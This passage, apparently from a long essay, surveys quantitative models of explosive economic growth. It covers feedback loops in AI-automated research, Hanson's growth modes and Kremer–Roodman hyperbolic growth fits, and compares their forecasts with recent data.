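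$$\frac{\lambda/\beta}{1-\alpha} > 1$$

With the US estimate of 0.32 and a capital share of a third, the left side is 0.48. Automating research alone is therefore not enough, and growth fades without another source. If adding machines does not lower ability the way hiring more human researchers does, the ratio might be 0.6, as noted earlier. The left side would then be 0.9, still just below the level needed for explosive growth.

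Automating production as well changes the result. If people can manufacture everything except land, which has a share of 5%, then $1-\alpha$ is 0.05 and the feedback is 6.4. The low returns to research in the US economy are therefore an obstacle to explosive growth only while human labour has a large share in production.

Returns to research also differ greatly between fields. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a continuous growth rate of 35% a year, while research effort rose 18-fold over some four decades, or about 7% a year. Effort had to keep growing, but each 1% increase yielded about 5% more progress. For chips, then, $\lambda/\beta$ is about 5, some fifteen times the figure for the whole economy. If AI speeds up chip research in particular, the economy-wide average is a poor predictor of the resulting progress.

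### Feedback between software, chips and the economy

Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Korinek study these differences in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, first circulated in 2025. Research in one sector can raise the productivity of research in others, and two feedback loops counteract the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the technological loop, better software and chips make AI systems better researchers, which then improve software and chips further. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, which pays for more chips and other research equipment.

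A simplified version with three fields shows how the loops add up. Let the capacity of AI researchers be the product of software efficiency, chip performance per dollar and spending on chips, and let spending grow in proportion to output. If AI does a fraction $f$ of the research in a field, and the inputs combine in Cobb-Douglas form, a 1% rise in capacity raises research effort there by $f$ percent. It eventually improves the field's technology by $f r$ percent, where $r$ is the field's value of $\lambda/\beta$. The total feedback is

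$$F = f_S\,r_S + f_H\,r_H + \frac{f_A\,r_A}{1-\alpha}$$

for software ($S$), chips ($H$) and all other technology ($A$). Growth is explosive if $F$ is above one. In a model with many sectors, the corresponding condition is that the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of feedbacks exceeds one.

The returns to software research are uncertain, so suppose $r_S$ is 0.9. The others are 5 for chips and 0.32 for everything else, and capital's share is a third:

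| Research that AI does | Total feedback |
|---|---|
| All research except software and chips | 0.48 |
| All software research | 0.90 |
| All software research and 5% of the rest | 1.17 |
| 16% of research in every field | 1.02 |

Automating just 5% of research outside software raises the total from below one to above one, almost entirely because of chips. Davidson and colleagues simulate this combination of full automation in software and 5% in other sectors using a more detailed model. In that model, growth reaches a singularity, the date at which the formula becomes infinite, within six years.

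Six years seems extremely short compared with the 40 in the computer-industry case, but software improves much faster than the rest of the economy. Suppose AI does all software research, the number of chips stays fixed, $\lambda$ is 1 and $r$ is 1.2. If $g_0$ is the initial rate of improvement, software becomes infinitely efficient after

$$t = \frac{1}{(1-1/r)\,g_0}$$

years. If software efficiency grows 2.7-fold a year at first, $g_0$ is 1 and the answer is six years. With the same returns but initial growth of 2% a year, the answer would be 300 years. So much of the gap in dates comes from where the feedback starts.

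This calculation is very sensitive to the returns. If $r$ is 1.1, the time almost doubles to 11 years. If $r$ is exactly 1, software keeps improving at its original rate, and below 1 progress slows.

The other doubtful step is the Cobb-Douglas form. It implies that if AI does 5% of chip research and keeps getting better, chip research speeds up forever. With an elasticity of 0.3 between research tasks, infinitely capable AI on 5% of them would give research effort a one-time increase of 2%, or 8% if the displaced researchers moved to other tasks. With that elasticity, the total feedback in the third row of the table would return to 0.90 in the long run, and growth would not explode.

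Fully automating software research removes its human bottlenecks, but others may remain. Testing a new way to train AI systems can require a lot of computing, and better software may not reduce the amount needed. If experiments are a strong complement to ideas, software research can advance only about as fast as the supply of chips grows. The need for real-world data, discussed earlier, could slow research in a similar way.

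Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, gives a third forecast. It also treats automation as gradual, but makes its pace depend on investment. Spending on chips and AI research determines how many tasks AI can do. Automating those tasks raises output, which makes further investment worthwhile. Rapid expansion costs extra, so the economy can't add unlimited chips at once. GATE is an interactive simulator and doesn't give a single date, but with its standard settings, growth rises far above historical rates while people still do many tasks. Jones and Tonetti count it among the models in which automating both production and research can lead to explosive growth.

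### Where the difference in dates comes from

Jones and Tonetti assume that research effort is a fixed fraction of output and that the same process automates research and production. Total research effort therefore cannot outgrow the economy, even if AI becomes much better at research. In Davidson and colleagues' model, the technological loop allows research effort to outgrow the economy, because better software immediately means more AI research on the same chips. Research can then accelerate for years before output does.

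That seems closer to how AI companies now work, since they use their own systems to write code and run experiments. But faster software research may not speed up economic growth much, because under Jones and Tonetti's assumptions even infinitely productive cognitive work would raise GDP only modestly. An explosion in software progress would lead to explosive growth in output only if better AI could also automate physical work.

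Substitutability and the speed of automation matter in a similar way. Jones and Tonetti's feedback can be approximated as

$$\Phi \approx \frac{g_{\text{people}} + \dfrac{x}{1-\varepsilon}}{g_Y}$$

where $x$ is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year at the start. With output growth of 3% and people improving by 0.5% a year, the feedback is as follows:

| Elasticity between tasks | Machines take over 1.7% of human tasks a year | Machines take over 4% a year |
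|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 1.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 2.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 2.83 |
| 0.7 | 2.06 | 4.61 |

Within the range that the evidence supports, the speed of automation affects the feedback more than the elasticity does. Raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the feedback by a third, while raising the rate of automation from that of private business to that of the computer industry doubles it. The elasticity would have to be 0.7 to have the same effect as the faster automation, and that is at the top of the range of estimates for capital and labour.

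The returns to research probably explain less of the gap than the $\lambda/\beta$ of one third suggests. Jones and Tonetti assume that 1% more ideas improves machines by 4.1%, or by 10% in the computer-industry case, so 1% more research effort eventually improves machines by 1.4% or 3.3%. These returns are similar to plausible ones for software and chips. Research in their model is slow mainly because effort grows only as fast as output.

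Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint on growth. This fits a survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, in which experts differed mainly over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less over how fast AI will progress. If this is right, better AI systems will not settle much of the argument, and evidence from industries where AI already does most of the tasks would be more useful.

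### If capable robots arrive by 2030

Weak links hold back growth in Jones and Tonetti's model only while people do the slow tasks. Peter McCluskey argues in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) that people will not be doing those tasks for long. He expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario.

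McCluskey thinks the arrival date of such robots explains nearly all the disagreement. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before recent AI could have had much effect on them, and McCluskey doubts that a trend from specialised machines applies to systems that can learn almost any task. Jones and Tonetti say some tasks may need people for decades, such as caring for a confused patient at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten. McCluskey expects AI to exceed human productivity by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. Some jobs, such as professional sports, may stay human, but an economy can expand its factories and power stations without automating those jobs.

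Jones is more cautious about how quickly a demonstration leads to widespread use, citing the more than 20 years that self-driving cars have taken since a US government competition in 2005. Jones also argues that the vast majority of weak links must disappear before growth accelerates.

McCluskey says that Jones's model would give fast growth with the earlier date for robots. A rough calculation shows that it also needs high investment or rapidly improving machines. Once machines do everything, output is proportional to capital, and it grows at the rate

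$$g_Y = g_B + i\,\frac{Y}{K} - d$$

Here $g_B$ is the rate at which machines improve, $i$ is the share of output that people invest and $d$ is depreciation. Jones and Tonetti set depreciation at 5% a year and start with capital worth 2.5 years of output. If that ratio still holds when the last task becomes automated, and machines improve at a constant rate from then on, growth reaches 30% after this many years:

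| Yearly improvement of machines | People invest 20% of output | People invest 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1% (private business) | 33 | 11 |
| 10% (computer industry) | 11 | 2 |

The 20% figure comes from Jones and Tonetti. With it, growth in the upper-left case would not reach 30% until the 2060s, even if machines could do everything in 2030. McCluskey's date of 2040 fits the model if machines everywhere improve about as fast as computers have, or if people invest about half of output, as in Binder's calculation. Both seem possible in an economy where capital earns very high returns. Research that grows with output would shorten all of these times.

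The calculation also assumes that there are enough robots as soon as the technology is ready. As cited earlier, Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million humanoid shipments in 2030. Even if each robot did the work of four people, that year's robots would replace about five million of the world's some 3.5 billion workers. If shipments then doubled every year, robots could do as much work as all of today's workers by around 2039.

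The 2030 date looks early, because today's humanoids are still far from doing a manual worker's job. If capable robots arrived five years later, the whole sequence would move back by about five years. That would matter for a forecast for 2040, but it is small compared with the gap between McCluskey's date and Jones and Tonetti's main scenario.

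## Hanson's forecast of the next growth mode from economic history

The models so far derive the growth rate of output from a mechanism, such as machines replacing workers. A forecaster can also extrapolate from how often growth has sped up in the past, and by how much. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) takes this approach and divides history into three growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. If the pattern continues, a fourth mode may arrive within a century, with output doubling every few weeks.

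Hanson (1998), writing in *Singularity* that September, called this trend the strongest argument for a sudden, enormous acceleration of growth, but wanted a theory to explain it. Hanson's best attempt at one was that growth depends on how fast the labour force can expand, and that machine workers would remove this limit. The model of machine labour, announced the same month, formalises that idea.

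### Two million years in 54 data points

Nobody measured world product for most of history, so Hanson relied mainly on estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong. *Estimating World GDP, One Million B.C.* (DeLong 1998) multiplies population by income per person. Income estimates begin in 1820, so DeLong inferred earlier incomes from population growth. He used the relationship between 1820 and the Second World War, when each extra percentage point of population growth went with about 1,165 dollars more income per person. Estimated income per person only doubled between 10,000 BC and 1800, while population rose more than 200-fold, so the growth in estimated world product before 1800 mostly reflects population growth.

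DeLong also multiplied the growth in income since 1800 by about four, because roughly three quarters of today's spending goes to kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. He called this adjustment somewhat arbitrary and published a second series without it. Output in the twentieth century rose 37-fold with the adjustment and 19-fold without it. Hanson used the adjusted series.

For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson replaced DeLong's figures with two newer population estimates: about 10,000 people two million years ago, and half a million around 750,000 BC. By 10,000 BC there were about four million. These figures imply similar doubling times, 221,000 years in the first period and 247,000 in the second, but three points are too few to establish whether growth was steady in between. The genetic evidence Hanson cites shows only that steady growth is possible. About a third of his 54 data points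 date from 1850 or later.

### Two fits to the same history

Hanson first modeled world product as a sum of exponential terms:

$$Y(t) = \sum_i c_i\,2^{t/T_i}$$

Term $i$ doubles every $T_i$ years. The slowest term is the largest at first, and faster ones overtake it later. Hanson chose the sizes and doubling times that minimised the squared errors in the logarithm of output. Four terms fit well, but three fit visibly worse. One of the four, with a doubling time of 58 years, is hard to interpret and seems to be there only because the sum of the farming and industry terms cannot produce a slow enough transition.

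The second version therefore combines three terms with a form of the CES function:

$$C(x,y) = \left(x^{a} + y^{a}\right)^{1/a}$$

Here $x$ is the old mode and $y$ is the new one. Hanson combined hunting with farming, then combined the result with industry, using a different power $a$ each time.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Times faster than the mode before | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
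| *Sum of four exponentials* | | | | |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 150 | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 270 | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 15 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 4 | 6.3 by 2000 |
| *CES combination of three* | | | | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 150 | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 | 9.2 by 2000 |

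The mode before hunting is the growth of animal brains. Over the last 550 million years, the size of the largest brain doubled about 16 times, or about once every 34 million years. Hanson includes this mode for comparison but acknowledges that brain size is not economic output.

Hanson prefers the CES version, but the two versions fit the data almost equally well. They have the same number of free parameters, and their average errors are 1.8% and 1.7%. The CES version's total squared error is 8.5% smaller. A simple hyperbolic curve has an average error of 10%.

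### Sharp and gradual transitions

The power $a$ determines how abruptly one mode replaces another. During a transition, the growth rate is a weighted average of the old and new rates:

$$g = (1-w)\,g_{\text{old}} + w\,g_{\text{new}}, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a\,(g_{\text{new}} - g_{\text{old}})(t - t_0)}}$$

The two terms are equal at the date $t_0$, when growth is halfway between the old rate and the new. A large $a$ makes the weight $w$ rise quickly. (The paper describes the growth rates as adding up when $a$ is zero. This must be a slip, because the formula gives their average.)

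For farming, $a$ is 2.4, and the weight takes about 2,400 years to rise from 10% to 90%, which is less than three of farming's doubling times. For industry, $a$ is 0.094, and the same rise takes about 430 years, or 68 doubling times. The rise for industry began around 1806 and would end around 2234. With a plain sum, where $a$ is one, it would take 40 years.

Hanson's explanation is that farming mostly substituted for hunting, since both needed the same land and labour, while industry complemented farming. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology improved farms. Hanson puts the dividing line between complements and substitutes at $a = 1$, where the usual elasticity of substitution is infinite. By the usual definition, farming and industry would be weak substitutes, with an elasticity of 1.1.

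In the March 2000 version of the paper, industry became dominant in 2019 instead of 2020. The late date puzzled the computer scientist Hal Finney, who at first took it for a typing error. Hanson replied that the world was still in the middle of the transition, with growth at about half its final rate. A final doubling time of 6.3 years is therefore consistent with an economy that had been doubling every 15 years. The formula gives growth of 5.0% a year in 2000, rising eventually to 11%.

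The "old" part of the economy can't simply be agriculture, then, because agriculture was only a small part of the economy by 2000. Hanson tentatively suggests that the way specialists create and spread scientific knowledge distinguishes the new mode. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, and the number of American engineers has doubled every 10.

### The forecasting rule

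To forecast the next growth mode, Hanson assumes that two numbers describe each transition: how many times faster the new mode grows than the old one, and how many times output doubled under the old mode. He also assumes that the values for every transition come from the same distributions, so past values indicate what the next ones might be.

Counting doublings instead of years makes sense if a faster mode needs an economy of some minimum size, density or level of technology. Farming may have been impossible until there were enough hunters, and industry until there were enough farmers. But this doesn't imply that the economy must grow by a similar factor before each new mode. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that there is no very strong reason to expect growth modes to follow any particular pattern, though it still considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable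 best guess.

In the CES version, industry's doubling time is 6.3 years. If the next mode is 144 times faster, as industry was compared with farming, output will double every 2.3 weeks. The other two past speed-ups give doubling times of 2.1 and 1.3 weeks. In the sum-of-exponentials version, industry doubles every 15 years, and the four past speed-ups give doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years.

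The forecast of a doubling time in weeks therefore depends on treating the industrial revolution as one transition. Its speed-up is then close to the earlier ones, and Hanson can describe the forecast as remarkably precise. If it was two transitions, the speed-ups were only 15-fold and 4-fold, and the longest forecast is about 90 times the CES estimate of 2.3 weeks. A difference of 8.5% in squared error is a weak basis for choosing between one transition and two. The 18-month doubling time from Hanson's model of machine labour lies within the wider range but is more than 30 times longer than the CES forecasts.

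The dates vary widely as well. The table shows when the next transition comes if industry lasts for as many doublings as an earlier mode:

| Version and method of counting | Unnamed mode | Farming | Hunting | Brain growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of exponentials | 1963 | 2032 | 2066 | 2162 |
| CES, all growth due to industry | – | 1976 | 1996 | 2072 |
| CES, growth of the industry term once dominant | – | 2067 | 2075 | 2120 |

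In the second row, Hanson compares world product with what farming alone would have produced. By this measure, industry had raised world product by 9.2 doublings, or almost 600-fold, by 2000, which is already more than hunting or farming achieved. In the third row, the count starts only when industry becomes dominant in 2020, so industry doesn't match farming's 7.6 doublings until 2067. Changing only the counting method moves the forecast by 91 years.

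A new transition would leave little time to prepare. If the economy doubled every 2.3 weeks in the new mode, and the transition were as gradual as the industrial revolution relative to its own pace, the weight on the new mode would rise from 10% to 90% in three years. In Hanson's illustration, growth first speeds up noticeably in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

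Hanson spelled out such a path year by year in an essay that Finney (2004) forwarded to a mailing list under the title *Robin Hanson*. Growth is 6% in 2040 and rises by about half a percentage point in 2041, no more than a normal fluctuation. It then reaches 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. These numbers follow from the transition formula, in which growth above the old rate initially multiplies by 4.4 every year.

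### How the forecast changed

Hanson's statements about the next mode have varied in speed and date, though they all expect a large jump:

| When Hanson wrote | Doubling time of the next mode | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | One month to four years | Within about 50 years |
| September 1998 | Two years, perhaps followed by a faster mode | Within a few decades |
| May 2000 | About two weeks | Within a century |
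| December 2000 | Two weeks or less | Within a century |
| 2004 | 7 to 16 days | Within about 70 years |
| 2008 | A week to a month | Overdue, or about 2075 |
| Later blog post | A month or less | Within a century or so |

The first row comes from *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a short message announcing the work. The second row comes from Finney's summary of the argument, which Hanson quoted in September without disputing. A year later, Hanson added that it would be presumptuous to project dozens of ever faster modes, but probably safe to project one or two.

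Hanson (2000), *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, reported that the forecast had moved to weeks by March 2000. The change was probably due mainly to the CES version, which gives only weeks, because the sum of exponentials still gives a range close to the original one month to four years.

In his later revisions in 2000, Hanson forecast a slightly faster next growth mode but made the claim more cautiously. He wrote in May that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century, but changed this to "could see" in the December text that Cold Takes quotes. In the abstract of the December version, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000), he gives the new doubling time in days and says the evidence only weakly suggests such a change.

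In IEEE Spectrum's 2008 article *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson assumed that growth would speed up 60- to 250-fold and forecast a new doubling time of a week to a month. Dividing the article's starting doubling time of 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. The published range fits a starting doubling time of about six years, so the article seems to combine the observed doubling time with a forecast based on the CES version.

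Hanson has kept the three-mode account since then, including in *The Age of Em* (2016). *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, restates the forecast that some time in the next century or so, the economy will shift within a five-year span to doubling every month or faster.

### A slower forecast from the same month

Hanson also published a very different forecast in June 1998. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998), he expected rapid growth in about a century and a half, as new technologies of all kinds gradually made investment more attractive.

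In this model, people save more only if they get a higher return, and investors receive only a fraction $i$ of the benefits of their investments, because others can copy improvements. Let $s$ be the share of capital that people use to make more capital, $p$ the rate at which they discount the future and $n$ population growth. With the essay's standard attitude to risk, income per person grows at

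$$g = \frac{s\,p - i\,n}{i - s}$$

(The essay prints a slightly different formula, but this one follows from its equations and matches its figures.) As $s$ approaches $i$, the denominator approaches zero and growth becomes extremely fast. Hanson estimated from past growth that the ratio $s/i$ was 13% in 1750, 34% in 1825, 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. If it keeps rising at its average pace from 1905 to 1995, it will reach 100% around 2155.

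With the essay's values of 3% for $p$, 1.4% for $n$ and a half for $i$, income per person grows 2% a year when the ratio is 68%, 5% when it is 80% and 13% when it is 90%. On the same trend, the ratio reaches 80% around 2055 and 90% around 2105, so growth would speed up over generations rather than within a few years.

The essay argues that a single new technology is unlikely to cause a sudden jump. For example, if computers become much cheaper but training people to use them does not, the cost of training limits the gains. Investors also compete to start each project as soon as it is barely worthwhile, which uses up much of the extra return on the best projects. To raise growth a lot, a technology has to improve even the worst project that anyone invests in.

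Finney asked in 2004 how this fitted with Hanson's prediction that some computer technology could start a new growth mode. The essay Finney forwarded partly answers this. Labour receives about 70% of world income, so machines that can do nearly all human tasks would affect almost every kind of production. Cheap energy or space colonies would have narrower effects. The 1998 essay allowed for such an exception in principle, but its date of 2150 assumes none appears.

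### A test on data up to 1900

Hanson checked the approach by fitting both versions to the data up to 1900 and forecasting the next hundred years. The sum of exponentials gave a 35-fold rise in output, close to the 37-fold rise in DeLong's series. The CES version gave only a 22-fold rise because it dated industry's dominance to 2060 instead of 2020. But it estimated industry's final doubling time at 6.4 years, almost the same as the 6.3 years estimated from the full data. Hanson concluded that the method estimates growth rates more reliably than dates.

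The accuracy of the 35-fold forecast may be partly luck. The last two terms of the sum have four adjustable numbers between them, while DeLong's series has only six points from 1700 to 1900. The test also uses DeLong's adjustment for new goods both to make the forecast and to check it, so it can't show whether the adjustment is right.

More importantly, the test covers only growth within a mode, not the rule for predicting the next one. We can try that rule on the end of farming, using only brain growth and hunting as past examples. Dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by each of the two earlier speed-ups gives a next doubling time of about four or six years. This is close to the 6.3 years for industry in the CES version, although the world economy has never sustained growth that fast. But if farming had lasted as many doublings as hunting, industry would have become dominant around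 the year 3200. If farming had lasted 16 doublings, as brain growth did, this would have happened around 9700.

So the rule again predicts the rate better than the date. Even this overstates how well the rule would have worked, because Hanson chose the modes in hindsight. A forecaster in 1500 would not have known which earlier changes to count.

### World growth since 2000

Both versions also imply growth rates for the years since 2000. Open Philanthropy puts world output in 2019 at 74 trillion dollars, twice the level of 2000. The International Monetary Fund's figure for growth in 2025, as noted earlier, is 3.5%. The last column adds 0.7 percentage points a year, the amount by which DeLong's adjustment for new goods raised growth between 1950 and 2000:

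| | CES version | Sum of exponentials | Actual | Actual, adjusted for new goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output, 2000 to 2019 | 2.7-fold | 2.4-fold | 2.0-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Growth in 2025 | 5.8% | 4.7% | 3.5% | 4.2% |

The sum of exponentials has done fairly well, especially after the adjustment. The CES version has done worse. It implied that growth would keep rising after 2000 as the world approached the final industrial rate, but growth has fallen below its average for the second half of the twentieth century. The Fund forecasts no such acceleration for 2026 or 2027.

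This is a problem for the forecast of two-week doublings, which starts from the CES version's estimate of a 6.3-year doubling time for mature industry. If industry's real doubling time is about 20 years, its speed-up over farming is 45-fold instead of 144-fold. The three past speed-ups then give a much wider range for the next doubling time, from four weeks to five months.

Slower growth also delays the next transition, because the rule is based on how many times the economy has doubled. In 2008 Hanson counted ten doublings in the industrial era and expected the sixteenth around 2075. That date is consistent with the CES version, in which growth rises. If the economy instead kept growing at 3.1% a year, the rate the IMF expects for 2026, the sixteenth doubling would come around 2140.

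No new growth mode had appeared by late 2026. Dates such as 1976 and 1996 have passed, and output at current growth rates takes about 22 years to double, not the one or two years that Finney mentioned in his summaries for "the next few decades". But the 50 years in Hanson's first message run until 2048, and the 70 years in the 2004 essay run until 2074. A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that "within a century or so" is hardly a prediction, since most people alive today will have died before anyone can check it. That objection is fair for the date, but the rise in growth implied by the CES version is easier to check, and it has not happened so far.

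### Two or three transitions as a sample

History contains only two completed transitions between economic growth modes, or three if brain growth counts as the first mode. How similar their speed-ups are depends on uncertain dates. *Phase transitions and AGI*, a LessWrong essay, notes that the hunting mode might have started around 200,000 BC, which would make its doubling time about ten times shorter. Farming would then have grown only about 25 times faster than hunting, and hunting 1,500 times faster than brains. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these two speed-ups gives a next doubling time of either three months or a day and a half.

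The same essay estimates how long industry might last from the lengths of the two earlier modes, 8.9 and 7.5 doublings. It assumes that a mode has the same chance of ending in each doubling, but that this chance is unknown. Starting from a standard uninformative prior, and given that industry has already lasted ten doublings, the probability that it lasts for more than $x$ further doublings is

$$\left(\frac{26.4}{26.4 + x}\right)^{2}$$

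The 26.4 is the sum of 8.9, 7.5 and 10. This gives a 14% chance of a transition within two doublings, about 27% within the next century at the current pace, and a median of 11 more doublings, or about 240 years. The essay also gives a simpler estimate. If each doubling has a 10% chance of a transition, the median is seven doublings, or about 155 years. A distribution with a heavier tail makes very long modes much more likely, but Hanson rejects this version because an economy probably cannot double thousands of times.

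These forecasts are much later than most of Hanson's because they allow the length of a mode to vary a great deal. Hanson's dates rely on past modes having lasted similar numbers of doublings. But if modes always lasted between 7.5 and 8.9 doublings, the industrial mode should already have ended by the essay's count. The longer it lasts, the stronger the evidence that modes can differ widely in length, which weakens the reason to expect the next transition soon.

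Evidence about particular technologies can change these odds. According to the essay, moving the median from its prior value to two doublings would require evidence that is six times as likely if the transition comes within two doublings as if it comes later. Its author thought that AI progress at the time fell far short of this standard, but AI has advanced a great deal since then, so that may have changed. The author also gave AI a 65% chance of causing the next transition if one came within about a hundred years. The cause could instead be a technology that nobody has noticed yet, since industry was not growing unusually fast in 1400, long before it caused the last transition.

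## Smooth acceleration and other readings of the same history

Hanson's forecast treats history as a few long stretches of steady growth with jumps between them. The main rival view is that growth has accelerated continuously, and that the agricultural and industrial revolutions were bumps in that acceleration.

### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer gave the best-known explanation in 1993, building on work by the demographer Ronald Lee. Better technology feeds more people, and more people have more ideas. Suppose production needs people, $P$, and a fixed amount of land with a product share of $f$:

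$$Y = A\,P^{1-f}$$

Until about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence. If income per person always returns to the same level, $\bar y$, population grows until $A P^{-f} = \bar y$. Each 1% improvement in technology then supports $1/f$ percent more people. If everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, technology improves at a rate proportional to population, $\dot A/A = \delta P$. Together these give

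$$\frac{\dot P}{P} = \frac{\delta}{f}\,P, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad P = \frac{f}{\delta\,(t_c - t)}$$

Population becomes infinite at the date $t_c$. Later researchers have mostly fitted a more general form to population or output:

$$\frac{\dot Y}{Y} = s\,Y^{B}$$

As in the model of self-reproducing robots, growth is hyperbolic if the exponent $B$ is above zero. An economy growing at the rate $g$ would then reach infinite size in $1/(Bg)$ years, with each doubling taking $2^{-B}$ times as long as the one before. In Kremer's simplest case, $B$ is one. Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) reports that Kremer's estimates from a million years of population data were 1.03 and 1.22. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds that the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the size of the world economy, using DeLong's estimates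 without the adjustment for new goods.

### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted such a curve to 2,000 years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date they evidently chose as a joke. Actual world population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion.

The curve fit world population well for about three decades. With $B$ equal to one and a starting population of 3 billion in 1960, it gives 6 billion in 1993, when the actual figure was about 5.6 billion, and 12 billion in 2010, when it was about 7 billion. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, as Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) notes.

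The link from output to population growth failed. In Kremer's model, any extra output goes into raising more children. But as incomes rose, parents had fewer children, and the world average fell from about 5 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. One explanation Roodman cites is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents spent more on each child.

Hyperbolic growth may also have begun much later than the 1960 fit suggested. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the curve with data from 10,000 BC to 2023. Population at first grew exponentially, doubling about every 1,400 years, and became hyperbolic only around 1700. Extrapolating the hyperbolic phase gives an infinite population in 2030.

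### Roodman's model with random shocks

Output has kept growing faster than population, so Roodman applied the idea to world product. His model is, informally,

$$\text{growth rate} = s\,Y^{B} + \delta + \text{random shock}$$

where $\delta$ now stands for depreciation. A plague or a lucky invention changes output, which changes growth in the following centuries. Kremer's method added a separate error to each observation and ignored these knock-on effects. Roodman handled them with mathematics that financial economists use for interest rates and share prices.

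Roodman's preferred data run from 1.6 billion dollars in 10,000 BC (4 million people at a subsistence income of 400 dollars) to 73.6 trillion in 2019. They give a $B$ of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output takes about two thirds as long as the one before. He simulated thousands of alternative histories from 10,000 BC. Output explodes before 3000 BC in some and after AD 5000 in others, but actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

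When the fitted model starts from 2019, its median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% confidence interval of 16 years either side. It gives a chance of only about 1 in $10^{69}$ that output never explodes, although Roodman had hoped that including randomness would make an explosion merely possible.

The date changes with the data:

| Data | $B$ | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred series | 0.55 | 2047 |
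| Lower estimates of early output | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Higher estimates of early output | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Starting in 1,000,000 BC | 0.63 | 2041 |
| The same, with yearly data after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| DeLong's series, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| Population instead of output | About 0.5 | 2175 |

The row ending in 2000 is the most informative. Adding 19 more years of data pushed the forecast date for reaching infinity 16 years later, so the date receded almost as fast as time passed.

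This happened because the model predicts growth from the size of the economy and gives no special weight to recent growth rates. With a $B$ of 0.55, reaching infinity in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5% in 2019, but growth had averaged under 4% since 2000. If output instead accelerated from the 3.1% growth that the IMF expects for 2026, with the same $B$, it would reach infinity around 2085.

Roodman also tested each observation against a model fitted only to earlier ones. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of what the data up to 1700 implied, and output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th. The observations since 1990 are all at low percentiles. A model with independent shocks should not produce such runs of high or low observations, and Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. A reader of Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post in favour of smooth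 acceleration, pointed out that output has doubled three times since 1965, while growth has fallen from about 6% to 3.5%. With Roodman's $B$, the growth rate should have tripled.

### How automation could restore the loop

Davidson argues that we should expect the slowdown under the theory of people and ideas. Before about 1880, labour, capital and technology all grew in response to output. Then birth rates fell in the leading economies, and higher output no longer led to more workers. Capital and technology alone did not have increasing returns, so growth stopped accelerating. If AI systems can do people's work, including research, higher output can lead to more workers again, because firms can build them.

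Roodman gives an example of how strong the full loop can be. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to add one unit of each. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The next generation can invest four times as much, so each input rises from two units to six, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

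But the restored loop may be weaker than the historical one. Roodman recalculated the US returns to research for a model in which output funds research, and his result implies a $\lambda/\beta$ of 0.25 instead of 0.32. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1, machines do all the work and land has a share of 5%. As its output approaches infinity, this economy follows the same power law, but with a $B$ of only one sixth. Each doubling then takes 11% less time than the one before, compared with 32% less in Roodman's fit. Growth would still be explosive, because machines can multiply quickly to begin with, but the historical value of $B$ is a poor guide to how quickly growth would then accelerate.

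### How much of the early data is guesswork

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found very little evidence that growth was already accelerating before the industrial revolution. Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. The better-grounded archaeological data sets are, if anything, weak evidence against hyperbolic growth.

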